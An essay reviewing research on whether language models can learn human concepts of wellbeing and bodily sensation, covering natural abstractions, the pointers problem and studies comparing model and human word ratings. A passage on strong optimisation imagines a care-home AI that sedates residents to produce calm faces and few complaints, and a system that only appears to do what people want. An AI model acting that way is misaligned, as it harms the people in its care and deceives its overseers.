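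Wellbeing fits the theorem less well. The obvious sources of evidence are how a person looks and behaves, and what she says about her life. These often agree, but both can mislead. A widow may keep her garden immaculate and tell her neighbours she is fine while crying most nights. Hospital staff made the opposite mistake about patients with spinal injuries, judging them worse off than they were. If each source made an observer only 75% sure whether someone was doing well, the limit would be 1.6 bits, which is far too high for the theorem to be useful. Two learners could still share the concept, but the theorem would give no reason to expect it.

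Someone who wants wellbeing to pass the test can choose different sources, such as one person's answers to the same questionnaire in March and in September. These probably agree quite well, but a learner may recover from them only how that person tends to fill in questionnaires. Chan and colleagues raise this difficulty in general terms. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, each one's position is evidence about the other's. Physicists also describe the same pair by their midpoint and the distance between them, and in that description the redundancy can vanish. Whether wellbeing is a natural latent may likewise depend on how someone divides up the evidence.

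The general concept of wellbeing is a better candidate for a natural abstraction than a particular person's wellbeing. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* makes a similar point about dogs. Any random set of a thousand or more dogs is enough to learn what dogs are like in general, and once a learner knows that, studying one set tells her little more about another. Likewise, in any two random sets of a thousand people, people would hate nausea, dread losing their children and suffer from loneliness. A learner could pick up these facts from either set and still have little idea how a particular person is doing. Doctors are often in the same position, and they usually ask the patient.

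Seen this way, a doctor's own body is one more source of evidence. If a learner can recover the concept of wellbeing from what people say and do, then the doctor's experience of illness mostly repeats information available elsewhere. But if some part of wellbeing shows up only in one's own sensations, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner without a body will grasp that part. The argument therefore depends on how much of what people feel shows in their words and actions.

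### Evidence that learners converge

Some of the best evidence for convergence comes from the chess program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself without studying human games, yet formed concepts that human players also use. But a chess program can generate all the evidence it needs by playing, while no program can learn what upsets people by playing against itself. For neural networks in general, Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Networks that learn from images often develop similar features. But copies of the language model BERT that were trained separately behaved differently on new tasks, and small networks that learned to solve the same mathematical problem represented it differently even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order.

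*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could supply a word from its description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". After 24 worked examples, Meta's LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. To check that it wasn't just copying the examples, the researchers gave it an example that paired the description it was about to see with a wrong answer. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong answer. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

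They then compared how 67 models internally represent the same concepts. These representations are long lists of numbers that can't be matched directly between models, so the researchers made a table for each model of how similar every pair of concepts was, and measured how well the tables matched. Two tables match better if, for instance, both place "moon" closer to "sun" than to "spoon". Models that got more than 70% of the words right had similar tables, while the tables of those below 50% differed from one another. Models whose tables more closely matched LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on other tests of language and reasoning (a correlation of 0.83).

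The tables also resembled human judgements. On a standard set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, LLaMA3-70B's representations correlated with the ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method. In another test, people had looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. Working only from descriptions of the objects, the model made the same choice 52% of the time, compared with 43% for FastText and 33% for guessing.

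This is weaker support for the natural abstraction hypothesis than it may seem. All these models learned from text that people wrote, much of it probably the same text, and that text already contained human categories such as "moon" and "spoon". Models can also resemble one another more than they resemble people. But if text passes on human concepts, a language model may be able to learn them without a body, even if not every possible learner would find them. The more serious limitation is that most of the concepts in the experiments were physical objects. A model can do well on objects and still have only a vague grasp of what it is to be worn out by an illness.

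A better test of convergence would compare learners trained on different kinds of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality despite such differences. Using pictures and captions from Wikipedia, the researchers compared networks that had seen only images with models that had seen only text. For each picture, they found the other pictures that the image network placed nearest to it, did the same for its caption with the language model, and counted how many neighbours matched. Better language models matched the image networks more closely. But even the best scored only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper leaves open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

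Later tests haven't settled the matter. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues built a translator between the internal codes of different text models without giving it the same sentence in both codes. This would be very hard if the codes weren't organised in similar ways. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just by being larger. When they corrected for size, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different networks.

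Networks can also make good predictions from concepts that people would reject. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. It mentions a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A model that judges how well patients are doing could take a similar shortcut and treat the word "wheelchair" as a sign of misery.

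### Inferring values from other values

Even a very large collection of text leaves out most of what any one person cares about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that a learner can fill in much of the rest by reasoning. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly wants, such as staying healthy and not being stung.

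De Font-Reaulx's point is that people value many things as means to other things. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every other outcome *x* that *o* affects

The term r(*o*) is what the outcome is worth to the person in itself. Impact is the difference it makes to her prospects for *x*, by her own beliefs. Suppose Miriam puts the value of getting flu at −10 and of avoiding it at 0, and thinks a vaccination would cut her risk from 15% to 5%. These numbers are invented, but with them

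Impact = (−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.15) = 1

If the sore arm is worth −0.2 to her, the vaccination is worth 0.8. A system that had seen her avoid people with flu could infer that she would probably want the vaccination, even if she had never mentioned one. It could also infer that she wants to avoid flu if it had only seen her get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx thinks the same structure lets people predict each other's attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened, even though there are no past examples to learn from.

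If he is right, a learner can work out many values from a much smaller number of basic ones. It still needs the basic ones, which might come from having a body. He quotes David Hume's remark that a man who exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, can give no further reason for hating pain. A learner that doesn't already know pain is bad can't work it out by reasoning about means and ends. But a language model is unlikely to miss that people hate pain, because they have written it so often. It is more likely to misjudge how bad one pain is compared with another.

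This kind of inference also fails when it rests on false beliefs. Most of the emergency staff who imagined a spinal cord injury seem to have reasoned much as de Font-Reaulx recommends, from what they valued to the conclusion that they wouldn't be glad to be alive. They were wrong because they misunderstood life with the injury, and a model with the same misunderstanding would make the same mistake.

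De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do about a person's false beliefs. He gives the example of a smoker who wouldn't smoke if he knew what it was doing to his health. The system could help him get what he wants now, or what he would want if he knew about the harm. Doctors face the same choice with patients who refuse treatment because they are wrong about what their lives will be like afterwards.

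### Whether human biology is too arbitrary

What is good for people depends on accidents of evolution. Humans enjoy sugar, for example, while cats can't taste it, and a learner that started from physics would have no reason to guess either fact. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considers a broader form of this objection. He grants that human values are more or less a random collection of rules of thumb that helped people's ancestors reproduce, so it might seem strange for them to be natural concepts for a machine.

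He replies that trees are also a mess of evolutionary accidents, yet neural networks still learn about them. Some networks have a single artificial neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that becomes active when a picture contains a tree. A concept can be natural even if what it summarises has a messy history. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction like "tree", and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns.

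This reply works well for accidents of evolution that everyone shares. Nearly all of the more than eight billion people alive feel sick after eating rotten fish, so a learner can discover this reaction from any large group of them, however arbitrary it is that humans evolved to have it. The reply works less well for facts about individuals. One chemotherapy patient may find the smell of coffee unbearable while another longs for a cup, and a learner couldn't work out which is which from knowledge of the species alone.

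In 2020, Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that neural networks and similar systems trained to predict things would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He later clarified that he meant the things people care about, raised his estimate for those to at least 85%, and said he was less certain about human values themselves. Wellbeing falls somewhere between the two. A son's wellbeing is one of the things his mother cares about, but what she counts as being well depends partly on her own values.

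### The pointers problem

If a model does contain a good concept of wellbeing, its developers still have to find the concept and make the system aim at it. *Alignment By Default* illustrates the difficulty with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they did, so it would contain everything there is to know about their values, but nobody could pick out the values by looking at the molecules. Wentworth thinks a neural network should be easier to search, because it has too little capacity to track molecules and must use summaries. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, because the theorems concern how much information one variable contains about another, and information can be present in a form that is practically impossible to decode, as in an encrypted file.

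*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a deeper difficulty, which is saying what the concept refers to. People care about things they infer but can't observe. A man who wants his sister to be happy would not be satisfied if she only looked happy to him. He may also care about the happiness of people he will never meet. His wishes are about the world, but he can express them only in terms of his own picture of it, which an AI system may not share.

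If an AI system learns by showing a person pictures of possible futures and asking which he prefers, it learns only about what he can see in the pictures. In Wentworth's example, people give low ratings to futures where mass graves appear in the news, and the system may conclude that they want mass killings to stay out of the news. *the pointers problem distilled* explains that no data could directly supply some things people value, such as what another person's happiness is like from the inside.

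A person's picture of the world may also contain things that don't exist. Wentworth asks what a system should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. In medicine, European doctors and their patients thought for centuries that health was a balance of four fluids called humours, and doctors bled people to restore it. A system that took this literally would have looked for the right amount of black bile, which doesn't exist. If it had instead treated the humours as a bad theory of something real, it might have worked out that patients wanted their fevers to end. Choosing between these readings would have required knowing which parts of the patients' beliefs to keep.

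Wellbeing is especially hard to single out because it is closely related to other concepts. A model that has learned from many medical conversations probably has separate concepts of how well a patient is doing, how well she says she is doing, and which answers people will approve of. All three fit most of the feedback developers can collect. By the test for natural latents, a patient's stated satisfaction may even be a better candidate than her actual wellbeing, since it shows up reliably across questionnaires.

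Wentworth thinks this could turn out well if the model already has a simple concept of human values, because further training might settle on that concept as the easiest way to score well. The feedback would have to be good enough to identify human values but too crude to reveal how developers collected it, and he doubts that this middle ground always exists. He put the chance of success at 10% to 20%, assuming the model had the concept to begin with. Multiplying by his 70% chance that it would have the concept gives 7% to 14%, in line with his estimate of 10% or so for the whole path. These are one person's guesses, and they predate today's chatbots, but he thought a model was much more likely to learn human values than to end up aiming at them.

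### Approximate concepts and strong optimisation

Wentworth and Lorell stress that their results still hold when a concept meets the conditions only approximately. However, the theorem measures error as an average, which can be small even if the concept fails badly in some cases. In their example with 1,000 flips, most of the 0.058 bits of uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair. For those coins, about 6% of the total, the majority in one batch is nearly a toss-up even for someone who has seen the other. Two learners would hardly ever disagree about randomly chosen coins, but they would disagree about half the time if someone deliberately picked coins to make them disagree.

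A system that pursues a goal hard can select cases where its concept of that goal is wrong, even if no one intends it to. For example, a care home manager might use an AI system to improve residents' wellbeing, which the system judges by calm faces and few complaints. These are reasonable signs among ordinary residents, but sedating everyone is one of the most effective ways to produce them. If the system's training included few heavily sedated people, its concept of wellbeing might have been accurate in almost every training case and still be wrong about the residents it has sedated. In practice, measures used in place of wellbeing, including pain scores, have caused broadly similar problems.

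The danger grows as a system's actions take people further from the lives it learned about. Wentworth thought that if developers kept trying training methods and keeping whatever seemed to work, the most likely failure was a system that appeared to do what people wanted but didn't. A cautious system can limit the damage by making small changes and checking the results. For example, it would need only a rough concept of wellbeing to advise the woman with the cramps, because it could ask her whether they had stopped.

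## How closely models rate bodily words as people do

Researchers can estimate how much of what people feel gets into text by asking people and language models the same questions about words. One question is how strongly, from 0 to 5, a person experiences the thing a word names through sensations inside the body. Most people would probably rate "nausea" 5 and "chair" near 0. If a model trained only on text gives similar ratings, then people's writing contains at least that much information about those sensations.

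In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with people's ratings. They concluded that models match people well on questions that don't mention the body, less well on the senses and worst on movement. (This is a different team from the one that tested models on "Earth's natural satellite".)

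### Eighteen questions about each word

The human ratings came from two collections, which psychologists call norms. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people from around the University of Glasgow, most of them young, rated words on qualities such as how good or bad the thing is, how exciting it is and how easy it is to imagine. Xu and colleagues used seven of these qualities. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people recruited online rated how much they experience each word through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hand and arm. The sixth sense is interoception, and *Words that make SENSE* (2026) explains that its rating covers emotional as well as visceral sensations, so "grief" can score highly alongside "nausea".

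Of these 18 dimensions, seven are non-sensorimotor, six are sensory and five are motor. "Non-sensorimotor" means only that the question doesn't name a sense or a body part. The label is loose, since excitement, for example, partly involves a racing heart.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. Each model rated the words four times. The original Lancaster question asked how much "you" experience a word, but the researchers kept getting the reply that the model had no biological body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. This was sensible, but it meant people were reporting their own experience while the models were predicting someone else's.

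### Two measures of agreement

The simpler measure is rank correlation, which compares the order in which two raters put the words. It is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. These ratings of four words are invented:

| Word | People: inside the body | People: taste | Model: inside the body | Model: taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nausea | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| hunger | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
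| lemon | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On sensations inside the body, the model swaps "nausea" and "hunger" and gets the rest of the order right. With *n* words and no ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Two words are each out by one place, so the result is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15), or 0.8.

The other measure, representational similarity, takes several dimensions at once. Like the comparison of 67 models' concepts, it checks whether two raters find the same pairs of words alike. Each word becomes a point whose coordinates are its ratings. For the people in the table, "nausea" and "lemon" are √((5 − 1)² + (1 − 4)²) = 5 apart. Four words make six pairs, so each rater has a list of six distances, and the rank correlation between the two lists is the representational similarity. Here it is only 0.26. The people's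 closest pair is "nausea" and "hunger", but the model gives a lemon no taste, which puts "lemon" right beside "chair". (The real study first rescaled the ratings so that every dimension counted equally.)

To judge whether a model's ratings correlated highly enough with people's, Xu and colleagues tested whether one run of the model matched a person's ratings less closely than another person's ratings did.

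A model reaches the human benchmark when it predicts a person's ratings about as well as another person's ratings would. This is easier than it sounds. Suppose that any two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, because each person combines a shared view with her own quirks. The average of a very large crowd would then correlate with any one person's ratings at √0.5, or about 0.71. A model that had learned the average view perfectly would do equally well, and so would exceed the benchmark. GPT-4 exceeded it on several dimensions, including how good or bad a thing is.

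### GPT-4 and the other three

The main counts show how often a model's ratings were not detectably less human-like than another person's. The last two columns separate GPT-4 from the other models.

| Dimensions | All four models | GPT-4 | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

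The totals in the first column decline steeply and combine two quite different results. GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini failed on every sensory and motor dimension. GPT-4 passed on more than half of them, narrowly failed most of the rest, and missed by a wide margin only on hearing.

GPT-4 did worse on bodily questions than on the others. All five of its failures were among the 11 sensory and motor dimensions. If the failures had been spread at random over all 18 dimensions, this would have happened about 5% of the time, so the counts alone are only moderate evidence of a pattern. But the averaged ratings also suggest one. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports a median correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's of 0.77 on the non-sensorimotor dimensions and 0.57 on the sensory and motor ones.

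Representational similarity also fell on bodily questions, but the pattern differed between the two companies' models. For the two OpenAI models taken together, the arrangement of words by the senses was nearly as human-like as the non-sensorimotor arrangement, and only the arrangement by movement was much less so. For the Google models, the sensory and movement arrangements were both far less human-like than the non-sensorimotor one, with no clear difference between the two.

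### Interoception

Interoception is the dimension closest to feeling ill, and GPT-4 did well on it. The study measures each model's shortfall from the human benchmark as a standardised difference, which was 0.11 for GPT-4, 1.84 for GPT-3.5, 3.46 for PaLM and 4.06 for Gemini. If the agreement scores follow bell curves with equal spread, two randomly chosen people would agree better than a person and GPT-4 about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no shortfall. The figure is 90% for GPT-3.5 and over 99% for PaLM and Gemini.

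None of the four models has a body, yet only three were far off, so the lack of a body can't by itself explain their errors. The study's title says that models without grounding don't recover the sensorimotor features of human concepts. That describes three of the models well, but it is misleading about GPT-4 and interoception.

The result also bears on the argument from the shared body, according to which one person has an advantage in knowing what another feels because she can consult her own body. The people in the benchmark had all been hungry and presumably all been sick, yet their ratings predicted a stranger's ratings hardly better than GPT-4's did.

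The benchmark for interoception was based on 105 pairs of people, and the comparison on 224 pairings of a person with a model, so the test would probably have missed a shortfall smaller than about 0.23. Both sets of norms were online before the researchers tested GPT-4, so it may have seen the ratings in training. Memorisation is unlikely to fully explain its agreement with people, because a model that had memorised the Lancaster ratings should have done well on hearing too.

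A more serious problem is that interoception includes emotions. A model could score well by learning that people feel "grief", "panic" and "joy" inside, and still confuse the sensations that matter in a clinic. The rating also can't distinguish two words that both score 5. A doctor needs to know that food relieves hunger and usually makes nausea worse, and a single number for each word doesn't include that information.

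### Whether images explain the improvement

Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 matched human ratings better than GPT-3.5 did largely because it had trained on images. GPT-4 improved most on the dimensions most closely tied to sight. In the human ratings, ease of imagining correlates strongly with sight (0.69), and taste hardly at all (0.01). The strength of a dimension's tie to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

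According to the 2023 version, some correlations with people's ratings rose sharply, from 0.27 to 0.76 for sight and from 0.26 to 0.91 for ease of imagining. The pattern weakened when the researchers replaced sight with dimensions less related to it, as expected if images were responsible.

But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than images. It was more capable overall, and the researchers acknowledge in the 2023 version that little public information existed about the other differences. The comparison therefore can't show which difference mattered, however neatly the 18 dimensions line up.

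Images are an especially poor explanation for the result on interoception. A photograph can show a man bent over a basin, but not what he feels. Interoception still counts as fairly close to sight in this analysis, which ignored whether a relationship was positive or negative. Words for inner feelings presumably tend to name things that nobody can see, which would make the relationship negative. Gemini, which had also trained on images, was further from people on interoception than PaLM, which hadn't, though the comparison is rough because PaLM returned sensory ratings for only 2,474 of the words. Taste also fits the theory poorly. It has almost no connection with sight, yet the shortfall on taste shrank from 2.79 in GPT-3.5 to 0.05 in GPT-4.

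Conde, González and colleagues (2025) later tested eight models in *Psycholinguistic Word Features* and found that the three that could take images were no better than the others at rating how much people experience words through sight. Images may well have helped GPT-4 with what things look like, but its ratings of inner sensations more probably improved because it had learned more from text or become better at answering this kind of question.

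### Later models

All four models are now old. Several generations have followed since the researchers collected GPT-4's ratings in May and June 2023. They later added DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, and found it comparable to GPT-4.

Conde and colleagues used the same two sets of norms but left out the body-part questions, which come with pictures. Their models, too, matched people better on the Glasgow qualities than on the senses, and the gap was large even for the best model, GPT-4o. Models also differed widely on particular words, which the averages don't show. People rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste and GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Google's small Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.01. Gemma's training text must have mentioned that lemons are sour, so the fault is more likely in how the model handled the question, particularly as the researchers kept the original wording about how much "you"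 experience the word.

The most recent comparison, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89. That ceiling is a harder standard than agreement with one other person, because it is the agreement between two groups of raters, whose averages smooth out individual quirks. Larger models did better. The 14 dimensions did not include interoception, so the result can't confirm GPT-4's performance on it.

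Sound may be a persistent weakness for models. GPT-4's ratings matched people's far less closely for hearing than for any other sense. Osaka University's *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (2026) reports that a model's ratings closely matched people's for how concrete words are, but not for how much a word's sound resembles its meaning.

Models did less well on interoception in a different kind of test. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 347 pictures that people had already rated. The models rated each picture's beauty, the emotions it aroused and the sensations it produced in seven parts of the body. They linked beauty to much the same emotions as people did, such as joy and admiration, but not to the same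 sensations. People felt more in the upper abdomen when they found a picture beautiful, and beauty had no clear relationship with sensation anywhere else. Most of the models' ratings lacked the link to the abdomen and instead linked beauty to less sensation in the hands and feet.

Beauty is very different from illness, and people rarely write about a faint stirring in the abdomen. But the result shows how a model could rate the word "nausea" correctly and still be wrong about how a particular sight affects someone's stomach. The word ratings test general knowledge that appears repeatedly in text, while predicting a reaction to one picture depends on details that people may never have written down.

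### Training models on human ratings

If a model's ratings differ from people's, developers can fine-tune it on human ratings, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They trained it on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words on all 11 sensory and motor dimensions, 25,938 examples in total, and then tested it on 1,572 other words.

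The extra training raised the model's representational similarity to people on the new words from 0.19 to 0.72. Before the training, its sight ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though the model could take images. Afterwards, the correlation was above 0.8 on seven of the 11 dimensions. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56, probably because people rate most words near zero for taste, which leaves little to learn from.

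The improvement carried over between languages. Training on Dutch ratings raised the similarity on English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings of movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35.

Before the extra training, the model's ratings for "shouter" were nearly flat across the 11 dimensions. Afterwards they peaked for hearing and the mouth, as people's ratings do. None of the training examples covered "shouter", so the model must already have had the information it needed. Training on human ratings mainly taught it to turn that information into numbers on this scale. Models without this extra training therefore score low partly because they answer the questionnaire badly, and their scores understate how much they have learned about bodies.

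Wu and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. This hardly improved its word ratings overall and did not improve those for interoception. If both tasks drew on one general understanding of bodily experience, practice at either should help with the other. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on a model's score for the word "nausea" to judge whether it will notice when patients feel sick.

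Fine-tuning a model on the answers of people who have bodies does not give the model any more of a body. Wu and colleagues therefore claim too much when they describe fine-tuning as a way to make a model's representations more embodied.

### Borrowed grounding

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that models get around the problem of grounding, or connecting words to the world, by relying on grounding that people have done and models have not. People connect words to the world by seeing, handling and feeling things, and by having to justify what they say to one another. Their writing keeps traces of this. For example, someone who has been seasick writes about ferries, pale faces and not wanting lunch, and a model that learns these patterns benefits from an experience it never had.

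They set this out as two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can read and interpret what others have written, and she also has direct experience of the world. A model trains on text and produces more text, which a person then has to interpret. No part of the model's route touches the world directly. Its output is sound, in their terms, if

claims a reader takes from the model's output ⊆ claims a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources

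where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Nothing in this condition requires the model to have felt anything. It can be right about nausea for as long as the people it learned from were right and wrote enough.

This fits the ratings quite well. People write a lot about feeling sick, sad or hungry, so a good enough model should rate those words much as people do. Writers seldom mention which muscles they use to pick up a cup, and movement was the domain where GPT-4 failed most often. Xu and colleagues offer this explanation and another, that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body, and their results fit both.

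A more sceptical reading is that matching people's ratings shows only that a model knows how people talk. Floridi and colleagues themselves come close to this view when they say a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that it is. Similarly, it would learn that people call rough crossings nauseating. The narrow effects of fine-tuning support this reading, as does Chlapanis and colleagues' finding that models agree with people far less when the task is to name whatever a word brings to mind.

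On both readings, the model lacks acquaintance with nausea, because it has no knowledge of what nausea is like. The readings differ on how far to trust the model to apply the concept. A model that has inherited the structure of people's experience should be able to handle a patient whose situation no one has described in quite that way, whereas one that has learned only which phrases go together should fail when the familiar phrases are missing. Ratings of single words can't distinguish these possibilities because they don't test the model on anything unfamiliar.

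Other researchers had already given language more credit as a source of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which models plainly learn. Floridi and colleagues reply that in people those relations rest on experience. Guy Dove points out that people also learn a great deal from language alone, though he accepts that they start from bodily experience. Conde and colleagues cite an estimate that a person needs to ground only about 1% of words, or some 400, in experience before she can learn the rest from definitions. On that estimate, a model would need to borrow human grounding for relatively few words, but these probably include bodily words such as "pain".

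Their argument is weakest on images. They count photographs as human-made content, which gives a model more to borrow but no contact with the world. But a photograph of a rash looks as it does because of the rash, whatever the photographer believed about it. A dermatologist who diagnoses from photographs learns about skin as well as what people say about it, and a model plausibly could too. This objection doesn't apply to nausea, which can't be photographed.

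New illnesses are harder for a model that learns about bodily experience from people's descriptions, because at first there are no descriptions to learn from. A model whose training ended in 2019 could not have learned anything about long Covid. Many doctors in 2020, despite having human bodies, also did not recognise it until patients began to describe it.

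## What models mention unprompted about abstract concepts

Asking someone how strongly she connects the word "nightmare" with emotion makes her think about emotion. If she is asked only what the word brings to mind, she might mention fear, sweating, or a film she saw last week. Patients rarely tell a doctor which parts of their lives to think about, so it matters what comes to the doctor's mind without a hint.

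Chlapanis and colleagues ran two experiments of this more open kind before their follow-up rating experiment. The same 21 models did much worse in the open experiments than in the rating experiment, where the best models came fairly close to people.

### Four answers for each noun

The first experiment repeats a German study, *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts* (Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer, 2018). The researchers asked 60 volunteers at Ulm University to write down, as spontaneously as possible, about four properties, situations or associations for each noun on a list. Ten people answered for each of 296 abstract nouns, and two coders sorted the answers into categories.

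| Category | Example for "sympathy" | Share of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | hug | 33.7% |
| Internal state and emotion | joy | 32.5% |
| Verbal association | sun | 26.0% |
| Social | friends | 7.8% |

A verbal association is an answer with some link to the noun that doesn't help to explain it, or another abstract word.

Several of the nouns relate to wellbeing, including "thirst", "fitness", "nightmare" and "dignity". "Fitness" was in a group for which people mostly named things they could see or do, "nightmare" was in a group that mostly made them think of internal states, and "dignity" was in the group with the most verbal associations. People evidently associate some of the things that matter to them with other words, so a verbal association is not in itself a sign of poor understanding.

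Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models English translations of 293 of the nouns and asked for exactly four properties for each. They repeated the full list ten times with nearly every model. They then used another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to sort the answers into the same four categories.

To compare a model with people, the researchers calculated what share of the answers to each noun fell into each of four categories. For each category, they correlated the model's shares with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. If people give many emotions for "nightmare" and hardly any for "theory", a model should do the same. A model that mentions emotions as often as people do, but for the wrong nouns, gets a low score. The published scores cover all the nouns together, so they don't show how models did on "thirst" or "dignity".

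### Poor lists from models that rate well

The best model in the first experiment, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, scored about 0.37. The researchers estimate that two separate panels of people would score about 0.97 against each other. Every model gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states and emotions than people did. The models' shares of sensorimotor and social answers were closer to people's. Larger models did no better. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.270 with 4 billion parameters and 0.196 with 27 billion.

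The second experiment repeats a 2024 study by Kelly and colleagues, in which people gave five clues to help a partner guess a word. It used 236 abstract words, half of them for emotions, and sorted the clues differently, with one category for introspection. The best model reached about 0.33 in the paper's main text and 0.36 in its full table. Two groups of people would reach 0.91.

| | Four properties | Five clues | Ratings |
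|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.348 | 0.361 | 0.679 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.281 | 0.717 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.169 | 0.760 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.241 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.256 | 0.170 | 0.719 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched people's ratings better than any other model but ranked second from last at giving clues. Its ratings reflect a good deal about how people connect words with emotion that its clues leave out.

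The strongest models' ratings may already be close to the human ceiling. The main text puts that ceiling at 0.89, but an appendix gives 0.78, which Sonnet nearly reaches. Larger models improved mainly on sensory content, where Gemma's score rose from −0.09 in the smallest version to 0.70 in the largest. On emotion, morality and related dimensions, even small models did fairly well, and size made little difference.

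The models' lists resembled one another more than they resembled people's, so learners can converge on concepts that differ from human ones. Similar further training may have given the models habits that a different kind of learner would lack.

Models scored between 0.29 and 0.53 on the 119 concrete nouns in the second experiment, which is why Chlapanis and colleagues think the gap is specific to abstract concepts. But people's agreement with one another on those nouns was also above 0.9, so the gap there is large too. If models also describe ordinary objects differently from people, a lack of feelings is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

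### Looking for the missing information

The researchers next looked inside two versions of Gemma 3 for the information that was missing from the lists. At each word, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and any one number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of simpler patterns, called features:

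activity ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity, and each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards the network for reproducing the original list while using few features at a time, so nearly all the *f*s are zero for any given word, which is what "sparse" means here. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as family relationships.

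Chlapanis and colleagues looked for features connected with people's categories. They had Gemini write ten riddle-like sentences for each of 426 nouns, each ending in the noun, and then removed that last word. One sentence for "surprise" described friends who seem to have forgotten a birthday and then jump out of the dark. The researchers kept the features that were active just before at least five missing nouns of the same kind, such as nouns for emotions. They then gave Gemma the nouns from the rating experiment, asked it to list properties, and recorded how active each feature was just before it answered.

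For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation with people's ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. One feature, which seems to respond to emotions and motives of all kinds, reached 0.65. Choosing the best of many features inflates these correlations, but luck can't explain values this high, because with 751 nouns a feature unrelated to the ratings would typically correlate at only about 1/√751, or 0.04.

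The researchers also tested whether the features affect what the model writes by steering it, which here meant holding one feature at a high value while Gemma listed properties. Steering with a feature for internal states increased answers of that kind by 9.4%, and a social feature increased social answers by 14.7%. The researchers treat this as a check that the features do roughly what they appear to do. Steering doesn't fix the model's answers, since a model that mentions emotions more often doesn't necessarily mention them for the right nouns.

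The researchers conclude that models have the relevant information but don't use it as people do when answering freely. The features were active when Gemma was about to list properties, which supports this conclusion. However, several of the features also respond to words outside their category, so they are at best rough counterparts of the human concepts.

### Other explanations for the gap

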